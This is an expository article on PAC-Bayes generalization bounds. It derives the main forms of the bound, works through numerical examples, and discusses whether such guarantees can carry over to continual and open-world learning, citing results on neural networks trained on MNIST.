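# PAC-Bayes bounds and whether they can give provable guarantees for continual and open-world learning

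## What is to be guaranteed: learning from fixed data, from a sequence of tasks and in an open world

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits the average error a randomised predictor will make on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's error on the training data and on a measure of how far training moved it from a starting distribution over possible predictors. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson, and then David McAllester, proved the first results of this kind in the late 1990s, and researchers have since used them to prove error limits for neural networks. The usual theorem assumes that the training data and the future data come from one fixed distribution. This assumption fails when a learner meets new tasks one after another, or objects of a kind it has never seen. The guarantees that can still be proved for such a learner depend on which assumption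 replaces it.

### Risk, samples and what "probably" covers

Suppose an animal shelter wants to sort new arrivals into cats and dogs by weight alone. It labels an animal a dog if the weight exceeds a threshold, such as 6 kg, and a cat otherwise. Each threshold gives a hypothesis, or predictor, and the shelter considers the 20 whole-kilogram thresholds from 1 to 20 kg. A loss is a number that scores one prediction, here 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new animal from a stated distribution P, which gives the probability of every pair of weight and species. With this loss, the risk is the long-run error rate.

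Nobody can compute the risk directly because P is unknown, as Alquier (2021) points out in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. But the shelter can use its records to compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the data seen. If the 6 kg rule mislabels 80 of 1,000 recorded animals, its empirical risk is 0.08.

To draw a conclusion about future animals from the 0.08, the standard theory assumes that the records are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each animal is drawn separately from the same distribution P. Six kittens left in one box are not independent draws, and if many puppies are abandoned every January, the distribution changes with the time of year.

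If the assumption does hold, and the shelter picked its rule h before looking at the n records, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where R is the risk and r the empirical risk. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 the margin is 0.048, so the risk is at most 0.128. But the shelter probably chose the 6 kg rule because it did best on these very records, and the winner of such a contest tends to look better than it is. The remedy is to make the inequality hold for all 20 rules at once. That turns ln(1/δ) into ln(20/δ) and raises the margin to 0.062, for a limit of 0.142. Alquier describes the logarithm of the number of rules as the price of learning which of them is best.

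Statements of this form are "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a notion that goes back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the margin and "probably" to the confidence level 1 − δ, which covers only the draw of the sample. If a great many shelters in identical circumstances each calculated a limit from their own 1,000 records, at least 99% of the limits would be true. The rest would be false because of an unlucky sample, and nothing in the arithmetic would show it. So 99% is neither the chance that the next animal gets the right label, which the bound puts at about 86% or better, nor the chance that the i.i.d. assumption was right. If a breeder of toy dogs opened next door, the error rate could climb to 40% and the theorem would still be correct, because it applies only to the old P.

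### A distribution over predictors

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the single rule with a probability distribution over rules. The shelter fixes a prior π, say probability 1/20 for each threshold, before it looks at the records. After looking at them, it chooses a posterior ρ, which will presumably favour thresholds near 6 kg. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the prior need not express anyone's belief, so long as it does not depend on the data used in the bound, and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule.

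A Gibbs predictor draws one hypothesis from the posterior ρ for each prediction, so two animals of the same weight can get different labels. Its risk is the average of R(h) over ρ. The hypotheses can also vote, weighted by ρ, which gives what Alquier calls the aggregated predictor. This predictor has a different risk, and a bound on one of the two risks does not automatically hold for the other.

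The price of moving from prior to posterior is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a finite set of hypotheses it is

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln( ρ(h) / π(h) ).

With only two thresholds, 5 kg and 6 kg, and a prior of one half on each, a posterior of 0.1 and 0.9 has a KL divergence from the prior of 0.1 × ln(0.2) + 0.9 × ln(1.8), or about 0.37. A posterior with all its probability on 6 kg gives ln 2, about 0.69, and a posterior equal to the prior gives 0. Swapping the prior and posterior in the first case changes the result from 0.37 to about 0.51.

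In a PAC-Bayes bound, KL(ρ‖π) replaces the logarithm of the number of rules. With a uniform prior over all 20 thresholds, a posterior concentrated on one threshold gives a KL term of ln 20, about 3.0, the same as the logarithm it replaces. A posterior spread evenly over five thresholds commits less, so its KL term is smaller, ln 4 or about 1.4. The argument also works for infinitely many hypotheses, where a bound based on their number fails.

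The divergence can be infinite. If the prior gives the 5 kg rule probability 0 and the posterior gives it 0.1, the sum contains the infinite term 0.1 × ln(0.1/0), however much data there is. The bound is then true but vacuous, because it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%. The divergence is also infinite when the prior spreads smoothly over the real-valued weights of a neural network and the posterior puts all its probability on one exact setting of them. This is one reason why PAC-Bayes bounds concern randomised predictors.

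### How the fixed distribution fails

Alquier remarks that the basic proofs use the i.i.d. assumption only to apply an inequality (Hoeffding's or Bernstein's) that bounds how far an average strays from its expectation. The rest of the argument still holds if a similar inequality can be justified on other grounds. Which grounds are plausible depends on how the data depart from being drawn from a single P.

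In one setting, the tasks change while their source stays the same. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) models this source as a task environment, an unknown distribution from which learning tasks are drawn. Each task is itself a distribution. For example, recognising one particular face is a task, and the environment also contains the tasks of recognising all the other faces. The learner uses the tasks it has seen to prepare for new ones. In an experiment that Baxter recounts, researchers trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. The i.i.d. assumption here applies to tasks, one level above examples.

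Data can also arrive as a stream in which each example depends on earlier ones, as in a time series, or in which the distribution drifts. A learner may also be trained on one distribution and used on another. Theorists call any such difference between distributions a distribution shift, and it matters whether only the inputs have changed or also their relation to the labels. If the shelter starts to receive more heavy animals but the share of dogs at each weight stays the same, only the inputs have changed. But if toy breeds come into fashion, so that a 3 kg animal is now often a dog, the relation between input and label has changed and the old records are misleading.

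Unknown classes, such as foxes shown to a classifier that separates cats from dogs, are harder. The old distribution gave the label "fox" probability zero, so foxes lie outside its support, the set of input and label pairs to which it gives any probability. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", so it will mislabel every fox wherever its threshold is set.

The problem can also come from the learner, when training on new data makes the predictor perform badly on an old task whose distribution hasn't changed.

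### Continual learning

van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream of data, "incremental" meaning that new learning should add to the old and not overwrite it. Neural networks are bad at this. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found otherwise: simple networks trained on one set of data and then another lost the first drastically, even after little training on the second. Lack of capacity is not the explanation, since the same network can learn both tasks when the examples come interleaved. In what follows, forgetting means the rise in risk on an earlier task after the learner has trained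 on later ones. It can be negative, when later learning happens to help.

The criterion for success depends on what the learner is told when it makes a prediction. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios on this basis. The table applies them to a learner that first studies cats and dogs and later cows and horses.

| Scenario | What the learner receives | What it must return | Example |
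|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The input and the identity of the task | A label within that task | Told that the animal is from the second batch, it chooses cow or horse |
| Domain-incremental | The input alone | A label from a set common to all tasks | It decides whether the animal is young or adult, whatever the species |
| Class-incremental | The input alone | One label out of all classes so far | It chooses among cat, dog, cow and horse |

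*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) ranks the task-incremental case as the easiest. Training a separate network for each task prevents forgetting, so a guarantee against forgetting is easy to obtain there, and the harder problem is to share what the tasks have in common. A class-incremental learner has to tell cats from cows even when no batch of training data contained both, so low error within each batch does not establish low error overall. The same data stream yields a different risk in each scenario, and a bound on one risk does not automatically bound another.

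Continual learning can be task-based, where one task ends before the next begins, or task-free, where each example comes from a mixture of the underlying tasks. The proportions of this mixture change over time, possibly gradually, and an old task may return. Theorems that add up a loss per task require at least some definition of where a task ends.

### Open-world learning

Even class-incremental learning normally assumes that every input belongs to a class the learner has already been trained on. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) dropped that assumption and formally defined the resulting open-world problem. At each time t there is a set of known classes, plus a label 0 reserved for "unknown". A solution needs a recognition function with a novelty detector, which either names a known class or returns 0; a labelling process for the rejected inputs, which people carry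 out in the paper; and an update that adds the newly labelled classes without retraining from scratch.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a deer when no deer appeared in its training data. The car should first slow down or stop, and learn about deer afterwards. In their version of the cycle, the system itself groups the rejected inputs into new classes. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world continual learning*, omit this step and take the labelled data for each new task as given. This is reasonable because the people who use the system must decide whether a new dog should count as "dog" or as a particular breed, and no theorem can determine that.

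The definitions also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues combine class-incremental learning with the detection of unknowns. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*, find no consensus on the formulation, and they include shifts within known classes, as when a robot learns "dog" from golden retrievers and later sees Labradors with the same label. According to *Open Horizons* (2025), researchers often evaluate rejection and incremental learning under different protocols, which makes it hard to see how they interact. "A guarantee for open-world learning" therefore has no settled meaning, and a theorem has to state which errors its loss counts: calling a fox a dog, rejecting a real dog as unknown, or failing to learn foxes once someone has labelled enough of them. Wang (2025), in *Information Theory in Open-world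 Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions*, proposes PAC-Bayes bounds as part of a route to provable open-world learning, but the proposal needs checking term by term.

### Three questions for any bound

A theorem may bound the risk on the next task, the forgetting on an old one, or the cumulative loss, which is the sum over time of the risk on each task or example when the learner meets it. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second with a model that does the reverse. Their average scores are the same, though one has forgotten everything and the other has learned nothing new. Alquier notes that most of the underlying inequalities still hold if the examples are independent but each comes from its own distribution, except that R now stands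 for the average risk over the distributions that produced the sample. For the shelter, the guarantee would therefore apply to last year's distributions.

If future data need not come from the same distribution as the training data, a bound on future risk needs some other assumption. Otherwise the future may consist entirely of cases that the chosen rule gets wrong, and no bound below 100% would hold. The replacement might be a common source of tasks, a limit on how strongly the present depends on the past, or a limit on how far the new distribution lies from the old. Regret bounds, from the theory of online learning, mostly need no assumption about where the data come from, but they guarantee less. They limit how much worse the learner does than the best fixed predictor in hindsight, which may itself be poor.

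A certificate is a bound whose every term the learner can compute from what it has or from assumptions stated in advance. Alquier distinguishes empirical bounds, which give a number such as "risk at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99", from oracle bounds, which contain unknown quantities such as the lowest risk any available predictor could reach. An oracle bound can explain why a method works and how fast it improves with more data, but it doesn't give the shelter a figure to report. Certificates are harder to obtain in continual learning because, in the usual setting described by Kim and colleagues, most of a task's training data are no longer accessible once the learner has finished the task. The learner then can't compute the current predictor's empirical risk on that task unless someone kept a sample. For an unknown class such as foxes, the learner has never had a sample, so any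 information about the class that the bound requires must be assumed.

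## How a PAC-Bayes bound is derived and what it says

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's analysis dates from 1997. McAllester's first bounds, from 1998, covered only finite or countable sets of hypotheses, and he extended them to arbitrary sets in 1999. The derivation below follows a later version by the statistician Olivier Catoni. Alquier starts from this version because small changes to its proof give nearly all the other bounds.

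The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the learner has n examples. R(ρ) is the average of the risk R(h) over h drawn from the posterior ρ, which is the risk of the Gibbs predictor. Likewise, r(ρ) is the average of the empirical risk r(h) over h drawn from ρ.

### Changing the measure

The learner chooses ρ after seeing the data, so ρ may favour hypotheses that look better on the sample than they are. The prior π cannot do this, because the learner fixed it earlier. The proof therefore begins by replacing an average under ρ with an average under π. Write E_ρ and E_π for these averages, and let φ be any bounded function that assigns a number to each hypothesis. Then for every ρ

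E_ρ[φ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^φ].

This is the change-of-measure inequality of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. To prove it, define a tilted version of the prior, π_φ(h) = π(h)e^φ(h) / E_π[e^φ]. Writing out the divergence of ρ from this distribution gives

KL(ρ‖π_φ) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[φ] + ln E_π[e^φ].

Because a KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality. The divergence is zero only when its two arguments are the same distribution, so the two sides are equal exactly when ρ is the tilted prior.

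In the shelter example, suppose the two thresholds, 5 kg and 6 kg, each have a prior of one half. If φ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, ln E_π[e^φ] is about 1.43. A posterior of 0.1 and 0.9 has an average φ of 1.8 and a KL divergence from the prior of 0.37, so the right-hand side is 0.37 + 1.43, which is also 1.80 to two decimals. The two sides are close because the tilted prior, 0.12 and 0.88, is almost the same as this posterior. With all the posterior probability on 6 kg, the average is 2 and the right-hand side is 2.13.

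### From the prior to a confidence level

Now let φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)), where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. This φ is large for a hypothesis whose record flatters it. The inequality becomes

λ(R(ρ) − r(ρ)) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln M, with M = E_π[e^(λ(R(h) − r(h)))].

This holds for every sample and every posterior ρ, so it does not yet involve any probability over the data. M depends on the sample but not on ρ, and the remaining step is to show that M is unlikely to be large.

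Hold one hypothesis h fixed and imagine drawing many samples. The exponent λ(R(h) − r(h)) is a sum of n terms, one per example, each equal to λ/n times the difference between R(h) and the loss on that example. Each term has mean zero and lies in an interval of length λ/n. Hoeffding's lemma states that the exponential of such a term has an expectation of at most e^(λ²/8n²). Multiplying the n factors together gives

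E_S[e^(λ(R(h) − r(h)))] ≤ e^(λ²/8n),

where E_S is the average over samples. The i.i.d. assumption enters at this step and nowhere else. Because all examples come from P, every term has mean zero, and because they are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations.

The next step requires a data-free prior. E_S[M] is an average over samples of an average over hypotheses drawn from π, and the order of the two averages can be swapped if π does not depend on the sample. For each hypothesis, the average over samples is at most e^(λ²/8n), so E_S[M] is too.

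With a prior that depends on the sample, the exchange fails. Suppose the shelter waited for its 1,000 records, put all its "prior" probability on the threshold that did best, and used the same distribution as its posterior. The KL term would be zero, and the shelter could claim the margin of 0.048 that belongs to a rule chosen in advance, although the winner among 20 rules needs 0.062. (There are legitimate ways to let data shape a prior, but they need separate data or an extra term.)

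Markov's inequality supplies the confidence level. A non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, M is at most e^(λ²/8n)/δ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives, for all posteriors ρ at once,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

This is Catoni's linear form. The learner can compute every term on the right-hand side, so the bound is a certificate when the i.i.d. assumption holds.

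The change of measure and Markov's inequality don't depend on which φ the proof uses. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, state the argument in this general form, which they credit to Pascal Germain and colleagues. For any φ that depends on the hypothesis and the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_ρ[φ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln( E_S E_π[e^φ] / δ ) for all ρ.

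To prove a new bound, one chooses a φ and finds a limit on its exponential moment, E_S E_π[e^φ].

### The Gibbs posterior

Since the linear form holds for every posterior, the learner may as well pick the one that makes it smallest. With λ fixed, only r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ depends on ρ. Setting φ = −λr in the change-of-measure inequality shows that this sum is never below −(1/λ) ln E_π[e^(−λr)], and that it reaches this value at the tilted prior

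ρ_λ(h) = π(h)e^(−λr(h)) / E_π[e^(−λr)].

This is the Gibbs posterior. Suppose the 6 kg rule makes 80 errors on the shelter's 1,000 records, the 5 kg rule makes 100, and both have the same prior probability. With λ = 50, the Gibbs posterior favours the 6 kg rule by about 2.7 to 1. With λ = 247, which minimises the bound for 20 equally likely rules at δ = 0.01, the odds are about 140 to 1. As λ falls towards zero, the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the rule with the fewest errors. The formula gives Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n, although that loss is usually not confined to the interval from 0 to 1.

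Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that the learner may prefer a class of posteriors other than the Gibbs posterior for computational reasons. The Gibbs posterior over a neural network's weights has no simple description, whereas a Gaussian posterior needs only a mean and a spread. Minimising the bound over Gaussians alone gives a somewhat larger value, but the bound remains valid.

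λ is harder to choose. A small λ increases the KL term and a large one increases λ/8n. The best value is √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), but this depends on the data through the KL divergence, and the proof requires λ to be fixed before the data are seen. Alquier therefore fixes a list of k candidate values, applies the theorem to each with confidence level δ/k, and uses whichever gives the smallest bound. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). For n = 60,000 there are twelve powers of e between 1 and n, so trying all of them adds ln 12, about 2.5, to the KL term. If the ideal λ lies within that range, the nearest candidate makes the margin at most about 13% larger than the ideal one.

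### The square-root and binary-KL forms

McAllester's form has no λ:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

It is the easiest to read, since it shows directly how the margin grows with the KL divergence and shrinks with the number of examples. McAllester's 1999 version had larger constants. The version here is the one that Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, derives from a stronger result, which Matthias Seeger and John Langford first proved and Andreas Maurer improved. It compares the two risks through the binary KL divergence,

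kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The Seeger–Maurer form is

kl( r(ρ) ‖ R(ρ) ) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The upper bound on the risk is the largest p for which kl(r(ρ)‖p) satisfies the inequality. This p has no closed formula, but kl(r(ρ)‖p) increases as p moves above r(ρ), so bisection can find it numerically. The square-root form of the bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

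The proof takes φ(h) = n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)). *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) shows that, for each fixed hypothesis, the expectation of e^φ is at most 2√n when n is at least 8. Among losses with a given mean, those that are always 0 or 1 give the largest expectation, and for these the unknown risk cancels, leaving a sum that depends only on n. The last step uses the convexity of kl, which makes the binary divergence between the averages r(ρ) and R(ρ) no larger than the average of the divergences.

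An earlier version had ln(2n) where Maurer has ln(2√n). In his example with n = 10,000, a limit that used to fail with probability 1/100 now fails with probability below 1/10,000. He also shows that for 0–1 losses the expectation is at least √n, so this derivation cannot remove the logarithm. Alquier reports a later study which found that, apart from the logarithmic term, no function other than kl seems to give a smaller bound on average.

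The linear form is convenient for optimisation and theory because its minimiser is known exactly. The binary-KL form is the natural choice for the final bound the learner reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner has 60,000 examples, its posterior has an average empirical risk of 0.03 and a KL divergence of 5,000 from the prior, and δ is 0.05. The logarithmic term ln(2√n/δ) is then about 9.2. In the square-root form, 5,009.2 divided by 120,000 is 0.0417, and its square root is 0.204. Adding the empirical risk gives a bound of 0.234.

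In the binary-KL form, the right-hand side is 5,009.2/60,000, or 0.0835. The bound on the error rate is the largest p for which kl(0.03‖p) is at most 0.0835. Since kl(0.03‖p) is 0.037 at p = 0.10 and 0.130 at p = 0.20, the bound lies between these two values of p, and a numerical search gives p = 0.154. With 95% confidence over the draw of the sample, the Gibbs predictor errs on at most 15.4% of new examples from the same distribution.

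The table repeats the calculation for other KL divergences. The linear form uses λ = 49,000 throughout, which is close to optimal for a divergence of 5,000.

| KL divergence | Linear form, λ = 49,000 | Square-root form | Binary-KL form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| 50,000 | 1.15 (vacuous) | 0.676 | 0.626 |

The linear form gives a good bound only when the KL divergence is close to the value for which λ is optimal. The binary-KL form improves the bound most when the empirical risk is low. Hoeffding's lemma allows for the worst case, a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A loss that is 1 only 3% of the time varies much less, and the binary-KL form takes this into account. If the empirical risk were zero and the KL divergence were still 5,000, the binary-KL form would give a bound of 0.080, compared with 0.204 for the square-root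 form. With zero empirical risk and a fixed KL divergence, the binary-KL bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Explicit formulas can avoid the numerical search. One from Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin is r + √(2rb) + 2b, where b is the right-hand side of the binary-KL form. It gives 0.070 at a divergence of 500, which is tighter than the square-root form, but 0.268 at 5,000, which is looser.

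The KL term dominates here, so requiring much higher confidence over the draw of the sample barely loosens the bound. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only 10.8 to 5,009.2 and raises the square-root limit by about 0.0002.

Maurer interprets the KL divergence as the information gained in specialising from the prior to the posterior. If the posterior is just the prior restricted to a set of hypotheses with prior probability s, the divergence is ln(1/s). Singling out a set with prior probability e^(−5,000) therefore takes a divergence of 5,000, which is about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. Even that much information, spread over 60,000 examples, adds 12 percentage points to the error limit. To get a small bound, the learner needs a prior under which good hypotheses are not too rare.

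### Why it matters that the bound holds for every posterior

The phrase "for all ρ" sits inside the probability statement. In the linear form, whether a sample is one of the unlucky 5% depends only on M, which does not involve the posterior. If the sample is not one of them, the bound holds for every ρ, however the learner chooses it. The learner can therefore train for any length of time, compare a thousand posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, without correcting for the search. It can also train by minimising the bound itself. Bastian and colleagues call the result a self-bounding algorithm, since it returns a predictor together with a guarantee for it.

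This freedom applies only to ρ. The learner has to fix the prior, δ, the number of examples n and, in the linear form, λ before seeing the data. If the learner keeps collecting examples until the bound looks good, n depends on the data, and the theorem in this form no longer applies.

### What the bound leaves out

A limit of 0.154 on R(ρ) applies to an average over hypotheses. It would hold even if 30% of the posterior consisted of networks that err half the time, provided the rest were nearly perfect. Someone who draws one network from the posterior and uses it for every prediction might draw one of the bad ones. Bastian and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should receive a single, reproducible answer.

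A "disintegrated" bound addresses this problem. Alquier's version replaces KL(ρ‖π) in the linear form with ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) for the hypothesis h that is drawn, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. But it applies to one learning procedure fixed in advance, so the learner can no longer use it to compare posteriors afterwards.

If the hypotheses vote instead, the majority can be wrong on an input only when hypotheses with at least half the posterior's weight are wrong on it, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the Gibbs predictor's. In the worked example this gives a bound of 0.308, although in practice a vote often does better than its average member.

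A third option is to use the network whose weights are the mean of the posterior. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, which it generally isn't for neural networks, this network's loss is at most the average loss over the posterior, so the bound carries over. In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) calculate the exact penalty for using the mean network and bound it using measures of how sharply the network's outputs change as the weights move away from the mean.

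R(ρ) is also an average over inputs, so a bound on it guarantees nothing about any particular input. Suppose 10% of the shelter's arrivals are toy dogs, and the predictor mislabels all of them and 6% of the other animals. Its risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.154, which just meets the limit in the example. The limit also no longer applies if the distribution changes. If toy dogs made up 40% of arrivals, the same predictor would mislabel about 44% of all arrivals.

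### Why the form suits a learner that keeps learning

The prior may come from earlier data, as long as those data are not used to compute the bound. Alquier recounts that Seeger split a sample in two, built the prior from one part and computed the bound on the other. A learner that receives its data in sequence already has such a split. It can use yesterday's posterior as today's prior, provided that today's examples are i.i.d. and independent of the earlier ones. Today's distribution may differ from yesterday's.

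The KL term then measures only how far each update moves the learner from yesterday's posterior, so earlier learning does not loosen the new bound. Suppose the learner in the worked example, already at a divergence of 5,000 from its original prior, receives 1,000 examples of a new task. It makes a small update, with a KL divergence of 20 from yesterday's posterior, and reaches an empirical risk of 0.03 on the new examples. The binary-KL form limits its risk on the new task to 0.087. If the divergence were measured from the original prior, where it is still about 5,000, the limit would be 0.995.

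For Gaussian posteriors the price has a simple formula. If the old and new posteriors have the same spread s in every weight, and their means are m₀ and m, then

KL = ‖m − m₀‖² / 2s²,

the squared distance between the means divided by twice the squared spread. A learner that has become very sure of its weights, so that s is small, pays heavily for any further movement. If s shrinks to a tenth of its former size, the same movement costs a hundred times as much. And if yesterday's posterior gave some hypothesis probability zero, any posterior that includes it today has an infinite KL divergence. A learner that expects new tasks therefore has a reason to keep its posterior broad, even if a narrower one would fit the current task slightly better.

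Another attraction is that the bound needs no fixed measure of the model's capacity. The older theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis relies on such a measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a margin of

√( 8 ln( 2((2n)^d + 1)/δ ) / n )

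for a class of VC dimension d. A linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has a VC dimension of 785. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 1.11, so the bound is vacuous even for this simple model. The margin is the same whichever classifier in the class the learner picks, and it grows if the class grows. In a PAC-Bayes bound, by contrast, a learner can add units to its network at no cost, as long as the new weights are independent of the old ones and have the same distribution in the prior and the posterior.

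A network's size affects the bound when training has to set the new weights precisely. Vashishtha argues that the effects of small random changes to a deep network's weights grow as they pass through its layers, so an accurate posterior must be narrow in every direction. With a broad Gaussian prior, the KL divergence then grows with the number of weights and with depth. Whether it stays small enough for a useful bound has to be tested empirically and depends heavily on the prior.

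A learner can always use an inherited prior, but it doesn't always help. If a new task has little in common with earlier ones, the learner must either move far from the prior, which makes the KL term large, or stay close and accept a high empirical risk. The bound holds either way, but it may be useless. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that experience alone cannot remove this difficulty. Theory can rule out either overfitting (risk far above the empirical risk) or underfitting (high empirical risk), but they find no way to rule out both without assumptions about the problem.

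Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 answers to each of 19 inputs. Each day the creatures face a new input, and only those that answer correctly survive. The survivors of the first three days are, in effect, the posterior that serves as the prior for the fourth. But if the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only 1 in 19 of them survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same holds for whole tasks. If every sequence of tasks is possible and none is favoured in advance, the tasks already seen carry no information about the next one.

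## Where the prior comes from and how tight the bounds are on neural networks

The worked example had a KL divergence of 5,000 and gave a bound of 15.4%. With the same 60,000 examples and the same empirical risk of 3%, the binary-KL bound reaches 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, at a divergence of about 33,500. For a network with half a million weights, that allows about a tenth of a bit per weight, whereas computers usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits. A useful bound therefore needs either a broad posterior that specifies most weights only loosely or a prior that is already close to where training will end.

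### Training on the bound itself

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy took the first route in 2017, for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained each network to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images from the MNIST dataset. After ordinary training, they gave each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread, and used gradient descent to adjust the means and spreads to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. They centred the prior, also a Gaussian, on the network's random starting weights, because trained weights tend to stay nearer to that point than to zero.

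For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the divergence was about 5,100 and the bound was 16.1%. The randomised network misclassified 3.4% of test images, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network it came from. Bounds for larger networks rose to about 22%, although their test errors were similar. When Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with random ones, the divergence rose to about 200,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should, because nobody can predict new random labels.

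Choosing the prior without seeing the data also worsens the fit. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to all ten digits and got a bound of 45.7%. The test error was 33.5%, because training kept the network close to the prior and so fit the data poorly.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

Splitting the sample, as Seeger did, can give a better prior. The second part is still a fresh i.i.d. sample whatever the first part contains, so the bound computed on the second part holds with probability 1 − δ.

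Using some of the data to choose the prior leaves a smaller n for the bound. Suppose the shelter picks its best threshold on 500 records, puts all the prior probability on it, and tests it on the other 500. The KL term is zero, but the margin is 0.068, compared with 0.062 if the shelter uses all 1,000 records and spreads the prior evenly over 20 candidate rules. At δ = 0.01, splitting the records in half gives a smaller margin only when there are more than 100 candidate rules.

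Neural networks can benefit far more. If training the prior on 30,000 of the 60,000 examples cuts the remaining divergence from 5,000 to 500, and the empirical risk stays at 3%, the bound falls from 15.4% to 7.2%. The bound improves only if the divergence drops below about 2,500, because it depends on the divergence per example and only half the examples remain to compute it.

In practice, nearly all the learning can happen while the prior is being built. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a network on 20% of the MNIST training images before making it random, and did the same with 60–70% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Later training moved the posterior from the prior by a KL divergence of less than 5 on average. With 99% confidence, the bounds on the error rate were 2.28% for MNIST and 14.04% for CIFAR-10, against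 test errors of 0.82% and 11.33%. These bounds are tight, but because the divergence is so small, the calculation is close to an ordinary test on held-out data.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

A split prior also discards information, because the bound has the same form whether the prior came from 50 examples or 50,000, and n counts only the examples left over. If a learner repeats the process batch by batch, its final confidence depends only on the last batch. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes this loss of information.

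Wu and colleagues repair it by rewriting the risk of the posterior as

R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − γR(π)] + γR(π),

where γ is a number chosen in advance, one half in their experiments. The last term is γ times the risk of the prior's own Gibbs predictor. That prior was itself once a posterior, relative to some earlier prior π₀, and a posterior may depend on any part of the data. The learner can therefore bound R(π) using all the examples, including those that trained π. The bracket is the excess loss, which the learner bounds on data that π has not used. If the two predictors tend to err on the same examples, the excess loss varies less than the loss itself, and an inequality sensitive to variance then gives a smaller margin. Applying the same step to R(π) makes the method recursive.

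The deepest version used eight portions of data, increasing in size from 469 images to 30,000. The first predictor had a test error of 53% and a bound of 61%. By the seventh predictor, the bound fell to 16.6%. The last step added half of that bound to a limit of 7.4% on the excess loss, which gave a final bound of 15.8%.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
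|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed before any data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Prior from half the data, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, two portions | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, eight portions | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

Splitting alone tightened the bound but made the predictor slightly worse. Sufficiently deep recursion improved both. Still, 9.7% is a high error rate for MNIST, where the ordinary network that Bazinet and colleagues trained misclassifies 0.5% of test images.

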